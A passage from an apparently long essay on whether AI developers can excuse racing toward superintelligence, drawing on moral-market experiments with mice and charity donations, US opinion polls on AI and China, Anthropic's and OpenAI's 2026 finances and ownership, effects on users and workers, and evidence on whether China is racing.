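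Just over 45 percent of those who decided alone took €10 to have a mouse killed. People were much more willing to kill in both kinds of market. In the larger one, about three-quarters would do it for €10 or less, and the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. When Falk and Szech ran the comparison with morally neutral goods, the setting made little difference.

A seller in the larger market could tell herself that a buyer she turned away would get a mouse from another seller. The press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) mentions this thought as one way markets might weaken people's scruples. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people also killed mice more often when they bargained with one buyer and there was no other seller. Prices also tend to fall when nine sellers compete for seven buyers, even if nobody's morals change.

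Other economists dispute the result. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that it should be read the opposite way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, reproduced the main effect but traced it to repetition. Falk and Szech had compared a single decision made alone with a series of chances to trade, and people who get many chances to sell a mouse may eventually give in, with or without a market. The experiment is therefore rather weak evidence about the excuse.

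### When one person is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech ran a much cleaner test in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019). They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mainly undergraduates, and showed them a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Of these, 124 decided alone. Each could take €10 and have the experimenters gas one healthy young mouse, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years.

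The other 128 people were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice were killed. The members chose at the same time and couldn't talk to each other, so each had to guess what the others would do.

When deciding alone, 46.0 percent of people took the money, compared with 58.6 percent in groups, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The effect on the mice was much larger. Every group included someone who took the money, so every mouse in the group condition died.

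Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely it was that all seven others had refused the money, in which case the member's own choice would decide whether the mice lived. People who thought the chance was small were far more likely to take the €10.

Their model of this reasoning is short. Let the value of €10 be 1, let c be how bad a person thinks it would be for the eight mice to die, and let b be the chance that everyone else refuses. Then

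taking the money is worth 1 − c, because the mice certainly die

refusing is worth −(1 − b)c, because the mice may die anyway

so taking the money is at least as good when c ≤ 1/b. Someone who is sure that her choice is decisive (b = 1) takes the money only if the deaths bother her no more than losing €10 would. If she puts the chance at 25 percent, she takes it even if they bother her four times as much, and at 5 percent, twenty times as much.

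This can spread through a group. A few people would kill the mice whatever anyone else did. That makes refusing look less useful to people with slightly stronger scruples, and once they give in, refusing looks hopeless to nearly everyone else. Falk and colleagues estimate from the choices and guesses that only about 9 percent of people would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had each decided alone, and that the average person found the eight deaths as bad as losing about €71. These figures depend on the model, but if they are roughly right, most people in the groups helped to bring about something they would have paid to prevent.

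Anyone who cares more about the mice than the €10 faces a stag hunt, and in a group of eight she usually can't count on the others.

About 18 percent of those who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing refused anyway, as Williams might have wanted George to. Falk and colleagues think this is low compared with what people say in surveys about imaginary dilemmas.

The number of people who took the money doesn't show whether taking it was right. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for his part in the Enron fraud. Fastow said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another chief financial officer, "but that doesn't excuse it".

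A laboratory had bred the mice for research they turned out to be unsuited for, and it would have gassed them all if not for the experiment. The experimenters could therefore say that the mice would have died anyway, but a participant who decided alone could not, because once she was in the experiment, her mouse lived if she refused.

### What people learn from each other

Falk and colleagues repeated the test with 481 people and a different harm. Each person could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, if even one person kept the money, the group's entire €120 donation was cancelled. Members of some groups chose at the same time, while members of others took turns and could see how many people had already kept the money. Group members then learned whether their donation had been cancelled and unexpectedly had to choose again.

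| Share of people who took the money | Alone | In a group, all at once | In a group, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
| Charity, first round | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |
| Charity, second round | About 40% | 70.8% | 86.3% |

Experience made people more selfish in groups but hardly changed those who decided alone, which fits the idea that people respond to what they expect from others. In the groups whose members all chose at once, no donation survived either round. At least two members of every group kept their money, so no one could have saved a donation alone. The excuse was therefore true for each person, although the eight together could have saved the donation.

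Falk and colleagues found no sign that participants exaggerated how selfish others were to feel better about being selfish themselves. They asked 87 uninvolved people to predict the results, and these predictions were about the same as the participants' own. Both groups overestimated how much one person's choice mattered. This is some evidence against the suspicion that AI developers invent their fears about China, though a developer has billions of dollars at stake instead of €10, and it is much easier to guess what other students will do than what a foreign government will.

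The groups that took turns are relevant to unilateral restraint because the first person to choose could set an example. In the first round, 17 of the 30 people who went first gave up their €10, but only two of those 17 donations were still in place after the seven choices that followed. First movers had estimated their chance of success at 31 percent on average, and in the second round 77 percent of them kept the money.

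Once someone had cancelled the donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose after that kept their €10. It is hard to blame them, because the donation was already cancelled and keeping the money cost the charity nothing more. An extra AI project, however, can add to the danger.

Group size also matters a great deal. In the first round of the charity experiment, 41.7 percent of people in the groups whose members chose at the same time gave up the money. At that rate, the chance that seven others would all give it up is about 0.2 percent (0.417⁷). With only one other person, the chance would be 41.7 percent, and refusing would look far less pointless.

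Falk and colleagues applied this to the mice by looking for equilibria, meaning patterns of choice that persist because everyone expects them and nobody wants to depart from them. With eight people there is only one equilibrium, and almost everyone who weighs consequences takes the money. With three people and the same eight mice, there are three equilibria, in which 14, 66 and 86 percent take the money. A contest between two governments is closer to the group of three, which is mildly encouraging for joint restraint. A contest among many companies, any of which could cause a catastrophe alone, is closer to the group of eight.

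### Whether a social norm weakens the excuse

A social norm is a group's shared view of which acts are acceptable. *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (Bartling, 2015) describes a large experimental study in which the excuse made no difference when a clear norm condemned the act. People behaved as if only their own conduct mattered. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reports the same pattern. It also reports that where no norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could otherwise take the selfish option.

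In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more careful, writing only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse. This caution seems right, because if people act the same way with and without the excuse, the norm may be keeping it from influencing them, or the experiment may have missed a small effect.

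This may be consistent with the mouse experiment. Most people would presumably say that killing animals for pocket money is wrong, but nearly half the participants did it when they decided alone, so the norm can't have been very clear to them. People also don't usually condemn someone for keeping €10 that could have gone to charity. Both experiments by Falk and colleagues may have used the kind of act for which the excuse works best.

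If the same is true outside the laboratory, it matters that people disagree about whether building superintelligence is reckless or admirable. A developer who expects praise from colleagues and investors will find the excuse easier to use than one who expects disgust. A widely shared norm against racing might then restrain some developers even before a treaty bound them. But the norm would have to compete with pressure from shareholders and defence ministries, which is much stronger than any pressure in these experiments.

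A norm may also fail if the few people who ignore it can do all the harm themselves. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a conference abstract on this research, cites a 2022 finding by Ziegler and colleagues that the excuse explains a complete collapse of moral standards in markets where each trader can make many trades. In such a market, one unscrupulous seller can replace several scrupulous ones. AI is such a market because one company can sell the same model to millions of customers.

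### What Americans say about safety and China

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June and asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, while 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. Three times as many said China is ahead as said the United States is, though many weren't sure.

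RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* makes public support look stronger. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Older people and men gave higher ratings. Pew's 43 percent and RAND's majority may reflect much the same opinions, since Pew offered a set of phrases and RAND a scale. RAND concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's picture of a race, but it also asks whether competition with China or the promise of the technology explains these attitudes. Someone who wants American leadership for the sake of jobs doesn't necessarily accept the reply that China will build AI anyway.

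Neither question mentions a drawback, and pollsters who do mention one get different results. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a poll of 2,299 registered voters from 23 to 28 March 2025. A majority, across party lines, preferred stricter AI rules at home even if the rules made American companies less competitive globally. In a later poll, Change Research described the drawback as possibly ceding the country's advantage to China, and more Republicans still wanted regulation than opposed it.

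The March 2025 poll also found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Voters who want both strict rules and a lead over China may not have thought much about the trade-off, or may doubt that there is one. They could also want both countries to slow down.

Two other polls have similar results but are easier to criticise. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition representing musicians, actors and writers, paid for that poll, and its members have a direct interest in the result. The poll also compared the popularity of separate opinions rather than asking people to choose between them.

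The older poll, which the AI Policy Institute ran in June 2024, did offer a choice. TIME presented the results as a rejection of the industry's argument for racing China without regulation. According to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach". The alternative was to build the most powerful systems quickly. But the careful option involved keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who mainly feared China could easily have picked it.

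These polls don't show how much mentioning China changes people's minds, because Change Research used different wordings at different times and opinion may have moved in between. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, describes an early experiment that tested messages about an arms race between the two countries. Its main lesson was that anyone warning the public about the dangers of such a race has to explain the trade-offs between policies. GovAI also worried that exaggerating China's abilities could increase tensions, and recommended testing how accurate information affects opinion. That test would be useful now, seven years later, because so many Americans are convinced that China is ahead.

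### Why voters and volunteers may not disagree

In the experiments, people seem to abandon their scruples once they expect others to do harm, while in the polls, most voters seem willing to accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety. Part of the difference may be that sounding responsible to a pollster costs nothing, whereas the volunteers had to give up €10 to avoid doing harm.

But the two kinds of evidence also concern different choices. A volunteer decides only for herself, whereas a voter who supports a law chooses a rule for every company in the country. Falk and colleagues' estimates imply that the average member of a group would have been much happier with a rule that stopped all eight from taking the money. The same person could take the €10 and vote for the rule without contradiction, just as an AI executive could keep building and ask for regulation.

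An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, however, and the polls don't test the reply that restraint is therefore futile, because "less competitive" suggests only that restraint has a downside. Supporting stricter rules is also much less than supporting a moratorium, so a politician can't cite these majorities as support for stopping.

A better survey would tell half its respondents, chosen at random, that China is certain to build the same system at the same time, tell the other half that China would probably slow down too, and ask both groups whether American companies should go ahead. It would also ask Chinese respondents the same question with the countries reversed, and include AI researchers from both countries. If support for restraint was much lower in the first group than in the second, that would suggest beliefs about China influence people's answers more than fear of AI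 does.

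## Who has gained from AI so far

The benefit argument starts from the claim that advanced AI brings its owners large benefits. Until recently, outsiders judged this claim mostly from leaks, because the leading American developers were private. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, and much of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed people who have seen its figures.

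### What the companies earn and lose

Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and a net loss of $41.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. These are the most reliable figures for either company, because American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a share prospectus. Anthropic also reported revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. These figures are less reliable because a company may publish part-year results without an audit, though investors can sue if they are misleading.

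Anthropic's net loss makes the business look much worse than it is. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic's shares had risen in value, so its promise to hand them over had become more expensive. Most of the loss is therefore a gain to the investors who hold the notes.

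The operating result, which leaves out that charge, was close to break-even. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its spending on computing rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the nine months. That implies a total of nearly $19 billion, more than half its revenue. Some of that money goes to Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic and own shares in it.

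OpenAI loses far more. Its revenue rose by about half, to $10 billion, in the third quarter, while its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion, according to press reports summarized by PYMNTS in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The reports describe a presentation to investors, and nobody has published audited accounts. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the loss at $13.5 billion without explaining the difference.

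OpenAI prefers to cite annualized revenue, which combines income from subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. This figure needs caution, because in October the company put it at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, said it was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

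| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion (company filing) | About $10 billion (press reports) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion (press reports) |
| Money in hand, end of September | $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments (company filing) | More than $130 billion (company statement) |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $895.4 billion (company filing) | About $750 billion by 2030 (press report) |
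| Valuation | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round |

Anthropic's commitments require it to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If OpenAI kept making an operating loss of $10.9 billion a quarter, its $130 billion would last about three years. But an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, and OpenAI's computing bills will probably grow. Both companies need either much higher sales or more money from investors.

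### Wealth on paper

On 18 November Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, closed at $87.64 two trading days later, and were at about $120 in early December, 45 percent above the offer price.

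At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Since the company had barely made an operating profit, nearly all of this value reflected expected future profits. In early forecasts, Morningstar valued a share at $92, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

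Some owners have already turned some of their paper wealth into cash. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows that the seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, which would have brought each about $280 million before costs. Each kept roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. So premise 1 is plainly true of the founders, whatever happens to the share price. It isn't true of every shareholder, since someone who bought at the opening price had lost 21 percent by the following Monday.

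Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The listing should also add many small owners, because funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will buy the shares on behalf of ordinary savers if Anthropic joins the index. Few of these savers would gain much, even if the shares rose a lot.

### Who controls them

Anthropic largely separates profit from control. Its founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, holds another that lets it elect four of the seven directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, neither special share carries a right to profits. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace most of the board, which has that power. Public shareholders can't outvote either the founders or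 the trust.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic warns investors that this duty may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The law permits such restraint but doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and members of the public who think the directors got the balance wrong have little power to change it.

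A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation. When the company restructured in 2025, the foundation held 26 percent of it, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. OpenAI said at the time that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent and that employees and other investors held the rest. Later funding rounds have probably reduced these percentages while making the stakes more valuable. A large part of OpenAI's gains therefore already belongs to a charity, although charities can spend money badly or very slowly.

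### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic and its founders have promised to give away far more than most companies do. The firmest of these promises is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which has received 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the fund was worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the offer price, in which case the first addition could come at $124.50 a share.

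Anthropic owns the entire fund. Unlike a charitable foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns, and the company has given no timetable for payments. TechCrunch estimated that employees have also pledged to give away about $23 billion in stock, which the company will match with another $53 billion.

The founders have separately promised 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, so nobody could sue a founder for backing out. Each founder who keeps the pledge will have about $4 billion left. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks the danger and promise of AI may make its donors unusually quick to give. But he says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's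 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Anthropic has so far committed much smaller sums: $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million for work on AI's effects on employment, and $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits. The total is $400 million, or less than 0.03 percent of the company's value at the offer price. That is a fair measure of what other people have received, but not of the founders' intentions, since most of them can't yet sell or give away many of their shares.

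Anthropic has said the fund might pay people directly if AI affects their jobs. This could make the hypothetical compensation real, at least for wages. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, warns that it may be hard to identify who lost work because of AI. Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead, which would avoid that problem. But if the whole fund had been divided among eight billion people on 23 November, each would have received about $9.

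### What users gain

Most people who benefit from AI today are users. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of those who use it each week. More than a billion others use it for free. OpenAI had operating costs of about $21 billion and revenue of $10 billion in one quarter, so its investors are paying for part of what these people receive. The investors hope to get the money back from advertising, higher prices or later products, so the subsidy may not last.

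The price of a given level of AI ability has also fallen very quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared prices for models that matched GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The price per million tokens (short pieces of text) fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Users of the newest models save less, because those models cost more and often produce more text when working through a problem.

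Economists try to measure users' gains by estimating consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay for it. If a student would pay $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20, her surplus is $30 a month. If she uses a free version that serves her just as well, her surplus is $50.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the annual surplus of American users in 2024. They used online choice experiments that asked people whether they would rather keep generative AI for a month or give it up in return for a payment. The average user wanted $98 to give it up. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly

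$98 × 82 million × 12 = $96 billion a year

or $97 billion before rounding. This was many times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned that year.

The estimate probably overstates what people would pay for AI, because people generally ask for more money to give something up than they would spend to get it. Some of the benefit may also come at other people's expense. A job applicant might want $98 to give up AI mainly because rival applicants still have it, and they might all be content if they all gave it up together. But the figure leaves out users in other countries and most of what businesses gain. It is also based on the models of 2024, and today's can do much more.

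Business customers provide better evidence that AI is useful, because they pay for it. By September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in a year, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Companies don't usually increase their spending that much on something useless, though some of the growth may be experiment or fashion. The customers' gains may reach the public through lower prices or better products, or they may stay with the customers' shareholders. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules, so not all of its customers are benefiting society.

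### How much innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers as lower prices.

Nordhaus inferred this share from economy-wide data on productivity, prices and profits, so it is an average that includes inventors who got nothing and a few who became billionaires. He attributed the low share to innovators capturing only about 7 percent of the gain at first, and to competitors then eroding their extra profits at about 20 percent a year.

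A simplified calculation shows how those numbers fit together. Suppose an innovation is worth the same amount to society every year, and its inventor's share starts at a and shrinks at a rate of λ. If d is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight, the inventor's share of the total value is

a × d / (d + λ)

With a = 7 percent, λ = 20 percent and d = 9 percent, this is about 2.2 percent. The result changes a great deal if competition is weaker:

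| Share captured at first | Yearly erosion of profits | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | None | 7% |
| 30% | 20% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% |
| 30% | None | 30% |

Only the first row uses Nordhaus's estimates. The other rows show what would have to change for AI's owners to do much better than earlier innovators.

So far, competition in AI looks fierce. Prices have collapsed, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales within a year, and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after customers had mixed reactions to its latest model. If this competition continues, owners may keep little of the value. But only a few companies can sign contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, and if that keeps out new competitors, the survivors could keep high profits for a long time.

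Investors seem to expect either very large benefits to society or an unusually large share for owners. If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value were 2.2 percent of the value it will create, the total would be about $68 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. That is possible if the benefits last for decades, but investors may instead expect Anthropic to keep far more than 2.2 percent, or they may have paid too much.

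AI could also differ from earlier technologies by replacing labour in general. Earlier machines replaced workers at some tasks and made them more useful at others, so most people could still earn a living and benefit from lower prices. If AI could do nearly every job for less than a person costs, income would go mainly to those who own AI systems, chips, land and energy. Things might be very cheap, but someone with no wage, property or public support couldn't buy them. Nordhaus's figure measures how innovators and consumers divide the gains, so it is little help in judging what happens to people who can no longer earn a living.

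Lasting power would be a bigger exception to the pattern. Competitors can undercut a drug company when its patent expires, but they could not undercut a government or company that used AI to prevent competition. If a developer gained a decisive strategic advantage, its share of the gains would depend on how much it chose to leave for everyone else, and no historical average could predict that.

### What workers have lost

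So far, the evidence that AI has harmed workers is mainly about young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

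The Stanford economists suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. Both points are consistent with AI having caused the decline.

Other causes could produce a similar pattern. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back just as ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford team tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same company, so that a shock to the whole company wouldn't distort the result. But this doesn't fully rule them out, because a company short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before other junior staff.

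Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no comparable effect in Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. This is strong evidence about people who had jobs in 2023 and 2024, but a survey of workers is less likely to include graduates who were never hired.

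Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab looked at the whole American workforce in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They found no clear sign of disruption in the mix of occupations 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because young people in a few occupations make up a small part of the workforce. AI probably hadn't caused widespread unemployment by 2025, but it may have made it harder for some young people to start a career.

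All three studies cover a time when models were weaker and used far less. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 1,200 percent in the year to September 2026, much of it from software that writes code, so results from 2024 and 2025 may be a poor guide to what happens to programmers next. A young programmer who can't find work may still enjoy free chatbots, but the average user values them at $98 a month, far less than a salary.

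### Cures that haven't arrived

The most attractive benefits of advanced AI are still promises. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about losing his father to a disease that later became curable and said AI could speed up medical progress, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In its prospectus, Anthropic writes of bringing about "an age of miracles", but its income comes mainly from selling coding and office tools to businesses.

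AI already helps scientists do research, and it is reasonable to hope that it will lead to cures. But the very long lives in Bostrom's models depend on superintelligence curing ageing, which is a far larger step. A defender who cites today's revenue as evidence of large benefits can't also count those extra centuries of life as benefits so far.

Even without cures for disease, "benefits to owners" leaves out what AI does for other people. Owners have gained enormously, though mostly on paper, and hundreds of millions of users have probably gained modestly. Defenders would have a stronger argument if they cited the gains to users, but they would then also have to count the people who have lost out.

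### The cost missing from the accounts

In its prospectus, Anthropic mentions "existential risks to society" and warns investors that autonomous AI could create liabilities that insurance may not cover, as Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. It also warns that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to make them safe, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*.

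Company accounts don't show the risk of an AI catastrophe as a cost. Under American accounting rules, a company records a possible loss only if it is probable and the company can estimate it. Shareholders also have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to pay for any further damage. Even a perfectly accurate share price would therefore leave out most of the harm that a catastrophe would do to other people.

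The omission could be large even if the risk is very small. If a company's work creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. At $10 million a life, close to the values American agencies use when they write safety rules, the cost is $80 billion, more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. At $1 million a life, it is $8 billion. Paying everyone $10,000 for a 1 percent risk would take $80 trillion, about 29 times the combined $2.75 trillion valuation of Anthropic and OpenAI.

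Nobody knows the right probability, so these calculations can't replace the company's accounts. Estimates of consumer surplus also leave out the danger to the world. Someone who wants $98 to give up a chatbot for a month is thinking about her own convenience, since giving it up would barely change that danger.

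## Whether China is racing, and whether a Chinese lead would be worse

A developer can admit that AI endangers other people and still argue that China would expose them to the same danger or a worse one. Whether that is true depends on what China is trying to build, how soon it could build it without American help, and what its leaders would do with it.

### What China is trying to build

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but that goal doesn't amount to a race for superintelligence.

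Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that China isn't racing in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China. He thinks Chinese strategy prioritizes long-term development, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. In a longer study, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

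Rendall and colleagues quote that sentence and agree with it. They don't see the secrecy and controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened limits on selling advanced chips to China.

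The "fiction" in Ó hÉigeartaigh's title refers to China's aims, not to what superintelligence could do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes another passage, in which he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep its lead indefinitely. So even if he is right about China today, the United States could still have reason to fear a later Chinese project.

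Spending also suggests that China isn't racing. Scott Alexander observes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, late 2025) that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and that China has no equivalent. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, is much poorer than the American giants and has little access to venture capital. The Chinese government would have to lead any building boom on the same scale.

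Alexander describes the Chinese plan as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip-making. Until then, it would use smuggled chips and stolen American advances to keep its models only a year or two behind. It would try to win by using those models in factories, robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than the Americans do. This is an informed guess based mostly on personal conversations, though he says two other analysts reached similar conclusions.

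Some Chinese executives are more ambitious than their government seems to be. Alibaba's chief executive has said AGI is now the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Alexander concedes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, believes in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report with the headline that China "is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

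Some Chinese discussion of superintelligence warns against it. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". A state newspaper probably wouldn't print that if the leadership had committed the country to an all-out race. But one researcher's views aren't government policy, and Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, has said that development is paramount.

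Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, objects that his argument relies heavily on China not believing in AGI. Beijing doesn't always say what it is focusing on. It has also moved enormous sums of money very quickly when it has seen a strategic opportunity, so its disbelief might not last long after an American breakthrough.

The case that China isn't racing is good, but it comes from fewer independent observers than it might seem. Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and one of his co-authors wrote Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which argues that the race story may rest on fundamental misconceptions. A secret project would also leave little trace in speeches and newspapers, although China would struggle to hide the necessary chips because it has so few.

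If China isn't racing, the futility version of the rejoinder is much weaker. The security version is less affected, because a defence ministry has to plan for what a rival could do if it changed its mind. Rendall and colleagues themselves worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

### How far behind China is

A government can change its mind in a month but needs much longer to build a chip industry, so Alexander puts most weight on computing power, which largely determines how good a model a country can train. He estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years, or half a generation to one generation of models.

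The gap looks different depending on what one measures:

| What is measured | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | United States ahead 10 to 1 | Leaves out how well each country uses its chips |
| Computing power added in 2026, without smuggling | United States ahead 31 to 1 | A projection from 2025 |
| The same, with smuggling at its usual rate | United States ahead 10 to 1 | Smugglers don't publish figures |
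| Ability to make advanced chips | China about ten years behind | Depends on future breakthroughs |
| Time to match a new kind of model | Four months | A single case |

Alexander takes the two figures for 2026 from projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They may already be too high, because the United States has since agreed to let the chip company Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Alexander warned that large legal exports could reduce the American advantage in new computing power to about 2 to 1.

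The last row of the table comes from an example in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay by two American law professors for the website Lawfare. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later.

The estimates of four months and one to two years may both be about right. OpenAI had presumably used o1 internally before releasing it, so the real delay was longer than four months. A new method is also easier to copy than a data centre, so DeepSeek could learn to build a reasoning model in four months and still lack the chips to train the largest models or serve as many customers.

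An American lead of one or two years is enough to refute the claim that an American stop would be futile. Even if Chinese companies then continued at their usual speed, the world would gain a year or two, and in Bostrom's models a year of safety research can remove a large part of the danger.

A defender of the security version has reason to worry about the same figures, because once the year or two had passed, China would be in front and would have much less reason to stop than a country that was behind.

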